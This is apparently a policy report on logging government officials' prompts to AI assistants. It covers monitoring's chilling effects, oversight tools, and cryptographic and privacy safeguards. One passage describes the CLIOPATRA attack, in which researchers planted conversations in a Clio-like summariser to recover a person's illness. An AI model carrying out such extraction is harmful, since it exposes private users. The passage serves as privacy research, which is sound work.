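Workers whose AI use was visible to an evaluator relied on it about 14% less and so made more mistakes, even though they knew the evaluator had been told to judge them on how accurate they would be with the same AI. Telling them the evaluator already knew about their strong records didn't help. They seem to have worried that relying on AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement. The worry was justified, because when Almog later asked workers to rate each other, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

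The evaluator saw only a count, so metadata was enough to change behaviour. The result is therefore relevant to the usage reports that platforms such as USAi can produce. It is less informative about Moreno, who has more to fear than looking unsure. Freelancers competing for their next job may also be more sensitive to an evaluator than permanent staff. The effect on officials could be smaller for ordinary work and much larger for questions about a superior's conduct.

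Scrutiny may lead some people to use AI more. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges who decide whether to hold defendants before trial. Just before competitive elections, judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. They returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards, and there was little change in how often released defendants misbehaved. The judges probably chose what would be easiest to defend in public. Officials might likewise send the assistant more prompts, useful or not, if their agency's leaders rewarded heavy use.

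Neither experiment involved typed questions. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared chatbot accounts, and interviewed 36 users. It found that users adjusted their behaviour because people on a shared account can often read each other's conversations. A shared account is closer to a content log than the setting Almog studied, but the study can't show how large the change was, because it had no comparison group and recruited many participants through the researchers' own contacts. The other readers were also friends, relatives or colleagues, who usually have less power over a user than a director has over an analyst.

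Research on internet use gives some idea of the size of the effect. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Visits fell by at least a fifth after Edward Snowden's leaks about NSA surveillance in June 2013, though other events could have contributed. Officials who accept an audit log every time they sign in have much more reason to expect scrutiny than members of the public, who had little reason to think that anyone would look at their own reading.

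If officials react in the same way, Moreno might use a personal phone, which would put a draft government report on a private account, or might guess what the law says and get it wrong. The inspector general would also lose the log entry that could have led to the director's order. When staff know that managers read the log, they may keep their most revealing questions out of it, which would make it less useful for oversight.

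Some evidence suggests that people mind less when software does the judging. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 people completed tasks in Minecraft under human, AI or combined management. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut pay by 40%, but workers were no less motivated and didn't feel less fairly treated. The researchers warn that this could make exploitation easier. Officials might similarly accept an automated ranking that they would resent from a supervisor, although a score for a game task is much less threatening than a score for loyalty.

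### Monitoring and autonomy in government work

Studies of officials suggest that monitoring helps when the task is simple and the result is easy to check. In Paraguay, the government gave some agricultural advisers phones that showed supervisors the advisers' locations. *Information Technology and Government Decentralization* (Dal Bó et al., 2021) found that the phones raised the share of farmers visited in the past week by 6 percentage points, or about 22%.

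A trial in India monitored officials' results rather than their movements. *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Karthik Muralidharan and colleagues, 2021) studied a programme that paid 5.7 million farmers. In randomly chosen areas, officials learned that callers would ask farmers whether they had been paid. The number of farmers who went unpaid fell by 7.8%.

For more complicated work, closer monitoring has been associated with worse results. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger, 2018) compared management practices in Nigeria's civil service with completion rates for about 4,700 public projects. Completion rates were 18% higher in organisations that gave staff more autonomy by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely organisations differ), and 14% lower in organisations that used monitoring and incentives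 more by the same measure. The study wasn't an experiment, so managers may have monitored staff more closely where projects were already in trouble.

In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Oriana Bandiera and colleagues describe an experiment with 600 officials who buy supplies for public offices in Punjab, Pakistan. They found that giving these officials more freedom from their auditors cut prices by 9% without lowering quality. The savings were greatest where the auditor tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. The auditors could block purchases as well as examine them, so the harm seems to have come from their control over the work rather than their knowledge of it. Auditors who could read an AI log but could not stop anyone's work might do less damage.

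Prompts resemble the Nigerian projects more than the Indian payments, because a farmer either received the money or didn't, but there is no simple test of whether Moreno asked a good question. If managers judged staff by their prompts, staff could improve their scores by asking questions that look good.

Research on workplaces in general gives little reason to expect that logging would improve officials' performance. Daniel Ravid and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (2023), combined 94 samples covering more than 23,000 workers. Monitoring had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01) and a small positive correlation with stress (0.11). These averages cover very different jobs and kinds of monitoring, so monitoring could still work well in some cases.

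Some people take advantage when nobody is checking. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) cites a field experiment in call centres in which workers responded strategically to monitoring, as "rational cheaters" would. It also cites an older theory that monitoring reduces effort by weakening people's own motivation to do the job. Both could be true of a government office, so a leader who read everyone's prompts to catch the cheaters would risk discouraging officials who were already motivated.

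### Automated supervision of officials in China

China's central leaders also depend on local officials who have reasons to mislead them. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone et al., 2022) examines what happened when China automated its air-pollution monitoring. Reported levels of one major pollutant immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher, which suggests that officials had been understating them. This is strong evidence that automatically collected data can give leaders more accurate information than their subordinates do.

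Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen found a limit to this kind of supervision in *Concealing Corruption* (2018). They obtained internal communications between a Chinese agency that monitored online complaints and the senior officials who received its reports. The agency systematically left out complaints of corruption that implicated lower-level officials or people connected to them. The complaints were public, but senior officials who relied on the reports wouldn't have learned about them.

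Neither study involved AI assistants, and officials can withhold a prompt more easily than a pollution reading, because they decide what to type but can't stop the air from reaching a sensor. Leaders who relied on a central log would also face the problem Pan and Chen describe, because the staff who search and summarise the log could leave out entries that embarrass their own superiors.

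## How much oversight is possible without a central log?

Without a central log, overseers can still learn which AI systems agencies use, how the most important ones work, and what an official asked in a case that someone has complained about. They have much more trouble finding unreported misconduct that spans several agencies.

### The federal AI inventory

President Trump first ordered agencies in December 2020 to list their uses of AI, and Congress later made the list a legal requirement. The latest combined inventory, for 2025, has 3,611 entries, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilt the list from OMB's data file. Sources differ on the number of agencies. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 56, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) and the AI Analytics inventory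 both give 41. The higher figure may include agencies that had nothing to list individually.

For each entry, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) asks agencies what problem the AI should solve, what it produces, who supplied it and whether it involves personal data. No field covers prompts or an administrator's default instructions. Agencies can report common uses, such as drafting documents and summarising reports, once for the whole agency. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* adds estimated licence counts for these categories, but a licence count doesn't show what anyone did with the software. The entry for Moreno's agency might show that staff use a chat assistant to draft documents but not mention the March figures.

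The inventory is more useful for showing how leaders have decided to use AI. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that the Administration for Children and Families, part of HHS, listed two tools that look for grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. A log of staff prompts might miss such tools, because they can run without an official entering a prompt.

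Tools that monitor staff may be harder to spot. OMB's list of common uses includes software that records and analyses the time people spend on tasks, and AI that manages security controls. An agency that used AI to monitor its employees might be able to report it under one of those headings without giving further detail.

### What agencies leave out

The Defense Department and intelligence agencies don't have to submit inventories of their AI use, and other agencies can omit national security systems and most research. According to Brookings, the inventory also doesn't cover AI that DOGE deployed. If DOGE did scan messages at the EPA, as Reuters' sources alleged, the inventory might not have shown it.

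Agencies also decide for themselves which uses are "high-impact", a label that brings extra safeguards. It applies when the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision with serious effects. Agencies gave the label to 445 uses and decided against it for another 110 that they had presumed were high-impact. Brookings found 32 uses that had lost their higher-risk label since 2024, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision. It would be much easier to tell whether AI plays any part in the decision.

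Even labelled uses often have incomplete entries. Brookings found that over 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some required information about safeguards. AI Analytics found that only 16 of the 445 reported an established way to appeal. That figure probably makes agencies look worse than they are, because OMB requires this information only for fully deployed uses, and an empty field doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing.

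Watchdogs can check an agency's AI inventory against other evidence. Bracken (2026) reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that the Small Business Administration's inspector general had found a fraud-detection pilot missing from the agency's inventory. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact because it could flag pandemic loans as fraudulent, but the agency's managers disagreed. Contracting documents from January 2026 describe a $300,000 fraud-prevention pilot with the data company Palantir, apparently the same project. A journalist could have compared those documents with the inventory without access to any prompts.

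The yearly totals are a poor measure of how much agencies use AI. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 in a year, and the agency told FedScoop that the main reason was a change in what it reported.

### Australia's transparency statements

Australia requires most of its national government bodies to publish a statement about their use of AI. For *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026), Pan, Gong and colleagues searched the websites of 173 bodies in November 2025. They found 101 statements and confirmed that 72 bodies had none, although their search could have missed a statement with an unusual title.

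The typical statement was about 500 words long and written at a college reading level. Every statement mentioned compliance with regulations, and 92% mentioned some form of monitoring. Only 74% discussed effects on the public, and 41% defined AI.

The definition of AI can determine what an agency discloses. The tax office, for example, doesn't count analytics that follow fixed rules as AI. Pan and colleagues warn that an agency could train a model on data, turn the model into fixed rules and leave them out of the statement, even though the rules might carry over errors from the data.

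Agencies that deal with vulnerable people tend to state what they don't use AI for. Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, says that it doesn't use AI to process claims and that a human makes the final decision. An auditor or whistleblower could show that a specific statement like this is false, which makes it more useful than a general commitment to responsible AI. But the statements rarely explain how staff check the AI's work or how often they overrule it.

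Many agencies list Microsoft 365 Copilot as a main use of AI. Pan and colleagues note that staff could use it for anything from routine emails to drafting policy, and the statements don't show which. Neither these statements nor the US inventory would reveal an official who used Copilot to hide figures from parliament.

### A file on the system behind a decision

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes a more detailed record for AI that affects people's rights. An agency would have to write a "Model and System Dossier" whenever it adopted a new AI system to help make regulations or decide individual cases. The dossier would document the AI system instead of everything an official types into it. It would join the administrative record, the file of evidence and reasons that a court examines when someone challenges an agency's action.

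| Part of the dossier | What the agency would record |
|---|---|
| Purpose and role | What the system does, whether it advises or decides, and when a person reviews its output |
| Data | What the system learned from and what it reads in use, with known gaps |
| Performance | Accuracy and error rates, including for different groups of people |
| Stress tests | Attempts to make the system fail, and what the agency did about the weaknesses |
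| Monitoring | How the agency will notice if performance gets worse |
| Explanations | What the agency can reconstruct about a single output, and how reliable that is |
| Changes | What the agency altered, when and why |
| Responsibility | Who owns the system and who can authorise changes |
| Vendor limits | The agency's audit rights, and anything the vendor keeps secret |

The amount of detail would depend on the stakes, so software that sorts mail would need much less than software that recommends refusing a disability benefit. An agency that made a significant change to a system would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the likely effects. These duties could apply even if the overall results stayed the same, such as when a benefits model began to rely on medical evidence instead of work history.

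Caputo calls the proposed form of court review "deference to audit". Judges would check whether the agency had tested, monitored and documented the model, and whether someone independent had verified that work, rather than evaluate the model themselves. If so, they would presume the technical part of the decision was reasonable. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw the audit missed, such as bias against a particular group. The auditors would include units inside agencies, inspectors general and GAO, with a central office for the highest-impact systems. Caputo suggests this office could be inside OMB, but OMB works for the president, so it would be badly placed to examine a system the White House wanted.

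The proposal would add paperwork to a government that Caputo already considers too slow. He answers that one audit can cover thousands of decisions, but concedes that the proposal fails if the cost of auditing rises as fast as the complexity of the systems. No agency has tried it, so nobody knows whether the cost will rise that fast.

A dossier could reveal that a benefits system wrongly refuses one group of people, or that someone quietly changed how it works. It would miss the order to Moreno, because a statistical report to Congress is neither a regulation nor a decision about an individual. It would also miss a caseworker who asked a general chatbot instead of using the approved system.

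The dossier wouldn't completely remove the need for logs, either. To find out whether human reviewers are really checking the AI, Caputo recommends measuring how often they overrule it and whether they approve cases faster than they could read them. That requires a record of what each reviewer decided and when. But the record would cover only casework and wouldn't have to include the text of anyone's questions.

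### Traces of AI in published documents

Outsiders can also look for AI use without the government's help. In a pilot study for *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (July 2026), Atkinson and O'Bryan ran 3,068 public documents through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. Pangram divides a document into passages, classifies each one and reports the share that AI appears to have written.

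The documents came from four US and six Chinese sources, with up to 100 from each source per year. Atkinson and O'Bryan compared documents from 2024, 2025 and early 2026 with those from 2021, before chatbots were widely available. The detector flagged almost nothing from 2021, and anything it did flag was almost certainly a false alarm. By 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing.

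| Source | Average share flagged, 2021 | Average share flagged, 2026 | 95% confidence interval, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper | 0% | 14% | 9–21% |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | 1% | 13% | 7–19% |
| China's Ministry of Science and Technology | 0% | 11% | 2–21% |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 0% | 10% | 4–17% |

News from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, averaged 8%, but there were only 13 documents, so the result wasn't significant. The White House science office scored zero on just five documents, which is very weak evidence about whether its staff use AI.

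The method can be applied to institutions that the federal inventory exempts, such as the US military, and can provide evidence against an agency's denial that it uses AI to write. But it measures only finished text, and many people who write for *Military Review* are officers expressing their own views, so AI use there may reveal little about how the Army makes decisions. Atkinson and O'Bryan acknowledge that paraphrasing can defeat detectors and that there is little independent evidence of how well Pangram works in Chinese. Pangram also helped fund the study, although its detector has been rated highly in independent evaluations.

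The study advises against accusing anyone on the basis of a single document. A high score wouldn't show misconduct anyway, because using AI to write a report is usually allowed. If Moreno's director had used AI to rewrite the report to Congress, the detector might flag the new wording, but it couldn't detect that the March figures were missing, which a reader might notice by comparing the report with last year's.

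### Logs that stay with each agency

Alternatively, each agency could keep its own log and open it only for a specific inquiry. This is close to how USAi already works, since GSA says it can't read the prompts of other agencies' staff. The important addition would be a rule that nobody, including the agency's own managers, could search the log without a recorded reason.

If Moreno complained to the inspector general in late November, the inspector general could request one office's entries about the report from a two-week period. Those entries would include the question, the response and the reference to the director's email. Nobody would have to search other offices' prompts.

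This arrangement works only if someone complains in time. Under USAi's schedule, the text would be deleted by mid-December, and the National Archives lets agencies delete most such entries unless someone has used them for official business. An agency might also delay the request, or open the log for its own purposes, as the Justice Department did with its record of Jayapal's searches.

### Three tasks compared

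| Method | Find an unlawful instruction | Find a pattern across agencies | Explain one decision to the person affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory or transparency statement | No | Shows which agencies report similar systems | Shows at most that the agency uses AI for such decisions |
| Dossier | Only if the instruction changed a documented system | Can show the same fault in several systems | Shows how the system works and its known errors |
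| Detecting AI text | No | Shows where AI writing is spreading | No |
| Agency-held log | Yes, if someone asked the AI about it and the entry survives | Only if agencies' watchdogs cooperate | Shows what the official asked about the case |
| Central log | Yes, with the same limits | Yes | Adds little to the agency's own log |

A central log has only a small advantage over an agency's own log when an official gives an unlawful instruction inside that agency. The agency's inspector general could search the local log for questions to the AI assistant about unlawful orders without waiting for a complaint. A central copy would help if the agency deleted its own log or the president removed the inspector general. Neither log would help if the director gave the order orally and nobody mentioned it to the assistant.

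A person who has lost a disability benefit needs to know what evidence the agency used, what part the AI played and how to appeal. The case file and a dossier can provide most of that. Caputo warns that AI can invent plausible reasons that had nothing to do with the outcome, so an agency should check every explanation against the file. If the caseworker used an ordinary chatbot to summarise the medical notes and the summary left out a diagnosis, the dossier wouldn't show the mistake. The claimant could find it if the agency saved that prompt and response in the case file, and wouldn't need access to anything else the caseworker had typed.

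A central log is most valuable for finding patterns, such as the twelve analysts' questions about the same order. Inspectors general who compared their separate logs could find that pattern too, but they would first have to suspect the order existed. Someone with a central log could sort all the prompts by subject and notice the cluster without knowing what to look for.

Inspectors general could get some of this benefit by having software sort each agency's prompts into the same categories and sharing only the weekly totals. Small totals would still need privacy protection, and the inspectors general would need a shared body, such as their existing council, to compare the results.

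## How can a log be protected from tampering and misuse?

Cryptography can make changes to a log easy to detect and can prevent anyone from reading it alone. Statistical methods can let an agency publish totals that reveal very little about any individual. None of these measures can recover a prompt that the system never recorded, or stop someone authorized to read an entry from misusing it.

### Detecting a changed entry

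Suppose the director persuades an administrator to edit Moreno's entry, replacing the question about the March figures with one about page numbers. In an ordinary database, nobody reading the entry later could tell that it had been changed.

A tamper-evident log lets others detect changes to its records. It relies on a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short code called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

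The simplest design is a hash chain, in which the system computes each entry's hash from that entry and the previous hash. Editing entry 400 therefore changes its hash and every later one. An administrator could recompute all of these hashes and leave a consistent chain, so the edit is detectable only if someone outside the administrator's control, such as the inspector general, had already saved the hash of entry 400 or a later entry.

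Checking an old entry in a chain means recomputing every hash between it and the saved one. A Merkle tree makes this check much quicker. The system hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies such a tree for website certificates, which browsers use to check that they have reached the real site. Issuers submit their certificates to public logs, where a site's owner can notice one that somebody else obtained in the site's name.

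Suppose an AI log has eight entries, Moreno's is the third, and the inspector general has saved the root hash of the log's Merkle tree. To show that Moreno's entry hasn't changed since then, the agency supplies the entry and three hashes from the tree. The inspector general hashes the entry, combines the result with the three hashes to compute a root, and checks that it matches the saved one.

| Step | Hash from the agency | What the inspector computes |
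|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Hash of entry 3, from its text |
| 2 | Entry 4 | Hash covering entries 3 and 4 |
| 3 | Entries 1 and 2 | Hash covering entries 1 to 4 |
| 4 | Entries 5 to 8 | Root, covering all eight entries |

If the text is the original, the result matches the saved root. If someone changed "March figures" to "page numbers", the hash in step 1 is different, and so is everything computed from it. The agency can't choose other hashes that lead back to the old root, because it would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

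Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 2^20 entries, or about a million, needs a proof of 20 hashes, which is 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The inspector doesn't have to read anyone else's prompts to check it. If an agency added 200,000 entries a day, the proof for a working year's log would need about 26 hashes.

Laurie and colleagues also describe a consistency proof, which shows that a newer log contains an older one unchanged, with new entries added only at the end. For a log of a million entries, the proof contains at most 21 hashes. An inspector who saved the log's root on Monday could ask for this proof on Friday and learn whether anyone had rewritten the log since.

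An agency using this method can still delete prompts after 30 days, as USAi does, because it can delete the text and keep the hash. If the inspector general had saved a copy of Moreno's entry before it was deleted, the hash would confirm the copy was authentic. But someone with the hash could work out a short prompt by hashing likely wordings until one matched. To prevent this, the system can mix a random number into each entry before hashing it, and store that number only with the text.

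### Entries that nobody recorded

A Merkle tree can't show that an entry is missing if it was never written. If an administrator turns logging off for an afternoon, the tree will look the same as if nobody had used the assistant then. The tree also can't show that an entry was true when it was recorded, since someone else could have typed the question from Moreno's account.

Certificate Transparency uses signed receipts to partly address the problem of missing entries. A log that accepts a certificate returns a signed, timestamped promise to include it within a fixed delay, and browsers can refuse certificates that have no receipt. A government could similarly have the model's host reject any prompt without a receipt from the log. It could also save a copy of each receipt on the user's device. If Moreno's entry later went missing, Moreno would have signed evidence that it should be in the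 log.

A second, independent source can reveal gaps that receipts miss. Suppose the cloud company bills an agency for 1,204 requests on a day when the log contains 1,190. The bill wouldn't show what the 14 missing requests contained, but an inspector could ask about them, and the company's timestamps might show when the gap occurred. Comparing the two counts could also help settle allegations of missing records like those at the National Labor Relations Board. The comparison would be much less useful if the same administrator could edit both sources. Neither source would cover a question that Moreno asked on a personal phone.

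A dishonest custodian could also keep two versions of the log and show one to the inspector general and the other to GAO. Each version would pass every test on its own. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't prevent this, and they don't define a method for comparing versions. An agency could make this much harder by publishing each day's root publicly, for instance in the *Federal Register*. A root is only 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about the prompts.

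### Dividing the key

None of this stops the director from reading the log. Encryption can, but whoever holds the key then has the power the administrator had before. The agency can avoid this by dividing the key among several people. *Sharing The Secret* (2026), a paper on privacy-preserving monitoring, cites the cryptographer Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) for the standard method, which uses points on a curve.

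Suppose the key is the number 12 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The system picks two random numbers, here 5 and 2, and uses them to draw the curve y = 12 + 5x + 2x². It gives each holder one point on the curve and then deletes the key and the curve.

| Holder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share (y) | 19 | 30 | 45 | 64 | 87 |

Only one curve of this type passes through any three of the points, and its height at x = 0 is the key. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the calculation is three times the first share, minus three times the second, plus the third: 57 − 90 + 45 = 12. If holders 1 and 2 meet without a third, they learn only that the key equals holder 3's share minus 33. Since that share could be any number, so could the key. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, so that two shares rule out no possible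 key.)

Any three of the five holders could together recover the key and open the log, but three absent or obstructive holders could block access for everyone. Requiring only two holders would make access harder to block, but two dishonest holders could then read everything.

Even experts can lose a key. The International Association for Cryptologic Research encrypted the votes in its 2025 election so that all three of its trustees were needed to decrypt the result. According to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, one trustee lost his key and the association had to void the election. The cryptographers had apparently worried more about collusion than about locking themselves out, according to heise online's *WTF*. The journalist Graham Turner reported that the association would in future require only two of the three keys and give its trustees clearer written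 procedures.

An agency that lost the key to its log could not recreate a year of prompts the way the association could rerun its election. It could limit the damage by using a different key for each office and week. Investigators looking into Moreno's director would then open only the relevant entries, and losing one key would not make the whole log unreadable.

Dividing the key protects only the encrypted copy. The AI model has to process the prompt as plain text, so someone who controls the application could copy it on its way to the model. Insider-threat software could also capture it from Moreno's screen. Three holders who open an entry properly can still pass it on. Searching an encrypted log for the twelve analysts who asked about the same order also requires decrypting many other people's questions.

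### Limiting the key to approved software

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that gives the decryption keys to approved software instead of people. The system collects statistics on the use of AI features on users' devices. Each device encrypts its data before uploading it and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it. A key service releases the decryption key only to those programs. Both the key service and the programs run in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor designed so that even the computer's operator can't see inside.

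The device uploads data only if the policy and the key service's software appear in a public transparency log. Outsiders can compare the log's entries with the published source code. Google has used the system in production, so the approach is practical at a large scale.

The most useful feature for a government log is that the policy is fixed when the data is uploaded. If Moreno's agency had approved only a program that counts prompts by subject, the director couldn't later add a program that lists names and run it on old entries. The agency could change the policy for new prompts, but the change would appear in the public log.

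Cheu and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their design. An operator might still learn something from the size of the encrypted files or how long a program takes to run, and preventing this remains a research problem. The design assumes that the chip manufacturer isn't working with the operator. The keys are supposed to expire, but outsiders can't verify that the data becomes unreadable on time. A policy that allows only totals would also keep the inspector general from reading Moreno's question, so the agency would have to write an exception for investigations before the prompts arrived.

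### Totals that protect individuals

A total can expose the person it counts, for example when it shows one legal question from an office of five people. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise to the total before publication. This guarantees that any published result is almost as likely whether or not a particular person's data is in the log.

A number called epsilon limits how much one record can affect the probability of a result. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition, in which adding or removing one record can multiply that probability by at most e^epsilon, apart from a small extra allowance in some versions. A smaller epsilon gives more privacy and requires more noise. For a count, the scale of the noise is the largest number of times one person can appear, divided by epsilon. With an epsilon of 0.5 and each official counted at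 most once, the scale is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2.

The table shows what the director might see if Moreno is the only person in the office who could have asked. The noise here is a whole number, and values farther from zero are less likely.

| Published count | Probability if Moreno did not ask (true count 0) | Probability if Moreno asked (true count 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 14.9% | 9.0% |
| 0 | 24.5% | 14.9% |
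| 1 | 14.9% | 24.5% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 9.0% |

In every row, the larger probability is about 1.65 (e^0.5) times the smaller one. A director who was 50% sure beforehand that Moreno had asked could therefore be at most 62% sure after seeing the count, even if the director knew what everyone else in the office had asked.

Larger patterns remain visible. If twelve analysts in three agencies asked about the same order, a single count across all three agencies would fall between 6 and 18 about 96% of the time. An inspector general could see that something unusual had happened without learning any names.

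The protection weakens as the agency publishes more, because the epsilons add up. If Moreno asked a similar question every week, ten weekly counts at 0.5 would have a combined epsilon of 5. In the worst case, this could raise the director's certainty from 50% to over 99%. The agency therefore needs to limit both the combined epsilon and the number of times each official can be counted in a total. If one official could be counted ten times, the noise scale would have to rise from 2 to 20, which would be too much noise to detect the twelve analysts.

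Differential privacy protects only the totals that the agency publishes. Somebody still holds the original log, and a director with access to it can search the individual records directly.

### AI-written summaries

Counts require someone to choose the categories first. AI companies have built tools that look for categories in the conversations themselves. The best documented is Anthropic's Clio, which the company renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

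1. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries into clusters, and drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts.
3. A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster.
4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that contain private information.

Analysts see only the clusters. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. On 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, the system assigned topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

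An inspector general might use such a tool to learn what an agency's staff were asking about without reading their prompts. But Anthropic has also used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam, which it then banned. An agency's leaders could likewise read a summary that mentions staff doubts about a report to Congress and then look for the employees who raised them. The summaries protect staff only if the people who read them can't also open the log.

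The 94% figure is also weak evidence of how well the tool would judge officials' conduct. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) cautions that the company measured accuracy for topics, not for judgements about behaviour or emotions. Even for topics, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their cluster. The model sometimes "assumes the worst", for example by describing ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". If someone asks it to identify a problem in every conversation, it will find one. If asked how each official had resisted instructions, it might classify Moreno's question as insubordination.

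Mistakes in a summary of log entries are hard to catch without reading the entries. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford and Oxford, along with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. Some questions that had worked well on a public dataset produced misleading categories on real conversations, and nobody could read those conversations to check the categories. An inspector would need to be able to open a few original entries before acting on a summary.

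### Can a summary leak what one person typed?

In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the clusters, but they don't offer a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Outside researchers disagree about how safe users are without one.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio. They planted conversations among real ones to discover the illness that an invented patient had discussed. Knowing only the patient's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the illness in up to 65% of cases, and were almost never wrong when they claimed to have found it. The attack succeeded less often when the system processed more conversations.

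Anthropic commissioned an audit of its pilot data. Specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from the published clusters, and failed. They could only link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic considers attacks using planted conversations impractical, because an attacker wouldn't know in advance which dates a study would cover, and the planted text would have to be picked in a random sample from a huge volume of traffic and then pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that giving outsiders access creates new motives for such attacks, and that an audit should assume a stronger attacker than seems most likely today.

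Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Anthropic was defending its own product and one of the three attackers, Peter Kairouz, also helped design Google's competing systems. Anthropic's argument seems reasonable for the data it published, but it is much weaker for a government office. A director can use the same assistant as Moreno, knows roughly when Moreno asked and what about, and might have a log of every prompt instead of a small random sample.

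Google's Urania offers a formal privacy guarantee. It applies differential privacy when it forms clusters, estimates their size and counts their keywords, and the AI model that writes each summary receives only the keywords. Google has since used Urania to study what people ask its image tools to do (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026).

This protection removes a lot of detail. At the weakest privacy setting Liu and colleagues tested, the summaries covered 72% of the topics found without the protection. At the strongest, they covered 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting had a combined epsilon of at least 4, which gives much weaker protection than the 0.5 in the example above.

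A newer Google system, described in *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), preserves more information. Analysts list their questions in advance, and the system sorts conversations into categories that fit those questions, then releases an artificial table with roughly the same statistics as the real data. With an epsilon of 1, an AI agent using only this table correctly answered 63% of factual questions about a public set of conversations, compared with 6% using Urania's summaries. The test favoured the new system because it was built to answer set questions, while Urania is for open-ended exploration. The new system's score also fell to 53% at an epsilon of 5, which adds less noise and should have improved the result, so small differences between these figures probably mean little.

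Having to list the questions first is a serious limitation for overseers, because they could miss the twelve analysts if nobody had thought to ask about the order. Clio might drop the analysts too, because it removes small clusters, which also hides individuals such as one worried official. Annamalai and colleagues give 50 conversations as an example of the minimum cluster size.

Urania and SHIP also define privacy for each conversation rather than each person. If an official has 20 conversations about the same subject, the guarantee for all of them together is 20 times weaker, which at an epsilon of 1 is practically no protection. Google seems to be working on this, since slides published in 2026 by USENIX, a computing association, give an epsilon of 1 per user for one stage of its production system.

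### Public proof of secret access

Investigators sometimes have to read the actual log entries, often in secret. Cryptographers have studied how the public could still check that such access follows the rules. Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and Dan Boneh designed protocols for carrying out warrants, and Jonathan Frankle and colleagues later proposed a public ledger for secret court orders in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018).

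The main tool is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Suppose the inspector general obtains an order to open one office's entries from 5 to 19 November. Before opening them, the inspector combines the order with a random number, hashes the result and publishes the hash. The hash doesn't reveal the order, but the inspector can no longer change the order without detection. When the inquiry ends, the inspector publishes the order and the random number, and anyone can check that they produce the published hash.

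The inspector can also publish a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It could confirm that every opened entry fell within the dates in the order, without disclosing the dates or the office.

If the Justice Department had used such a system for its log of searches in the Epstein files, Attorney General Pam Bondi's printout would have left a public record that somebody opened part of the log shortly before the hearing. The record would not have shown whose searches they looked up, but Congress could then have asked for the order that authorised the access.

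The methods of Kroll and his colleagues apply when investigators already know whose records they want. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) covers the search for unknown people, using techniques such as finding the names that appear on several lists without revealing the others. Inspectors could use similar techniques to look for a pattern across agencies. As the paper notes, its protocols don't yet prevent a rogue agent from altering the underlying data to incriminate someone, and a tamper-evident log would help with that.

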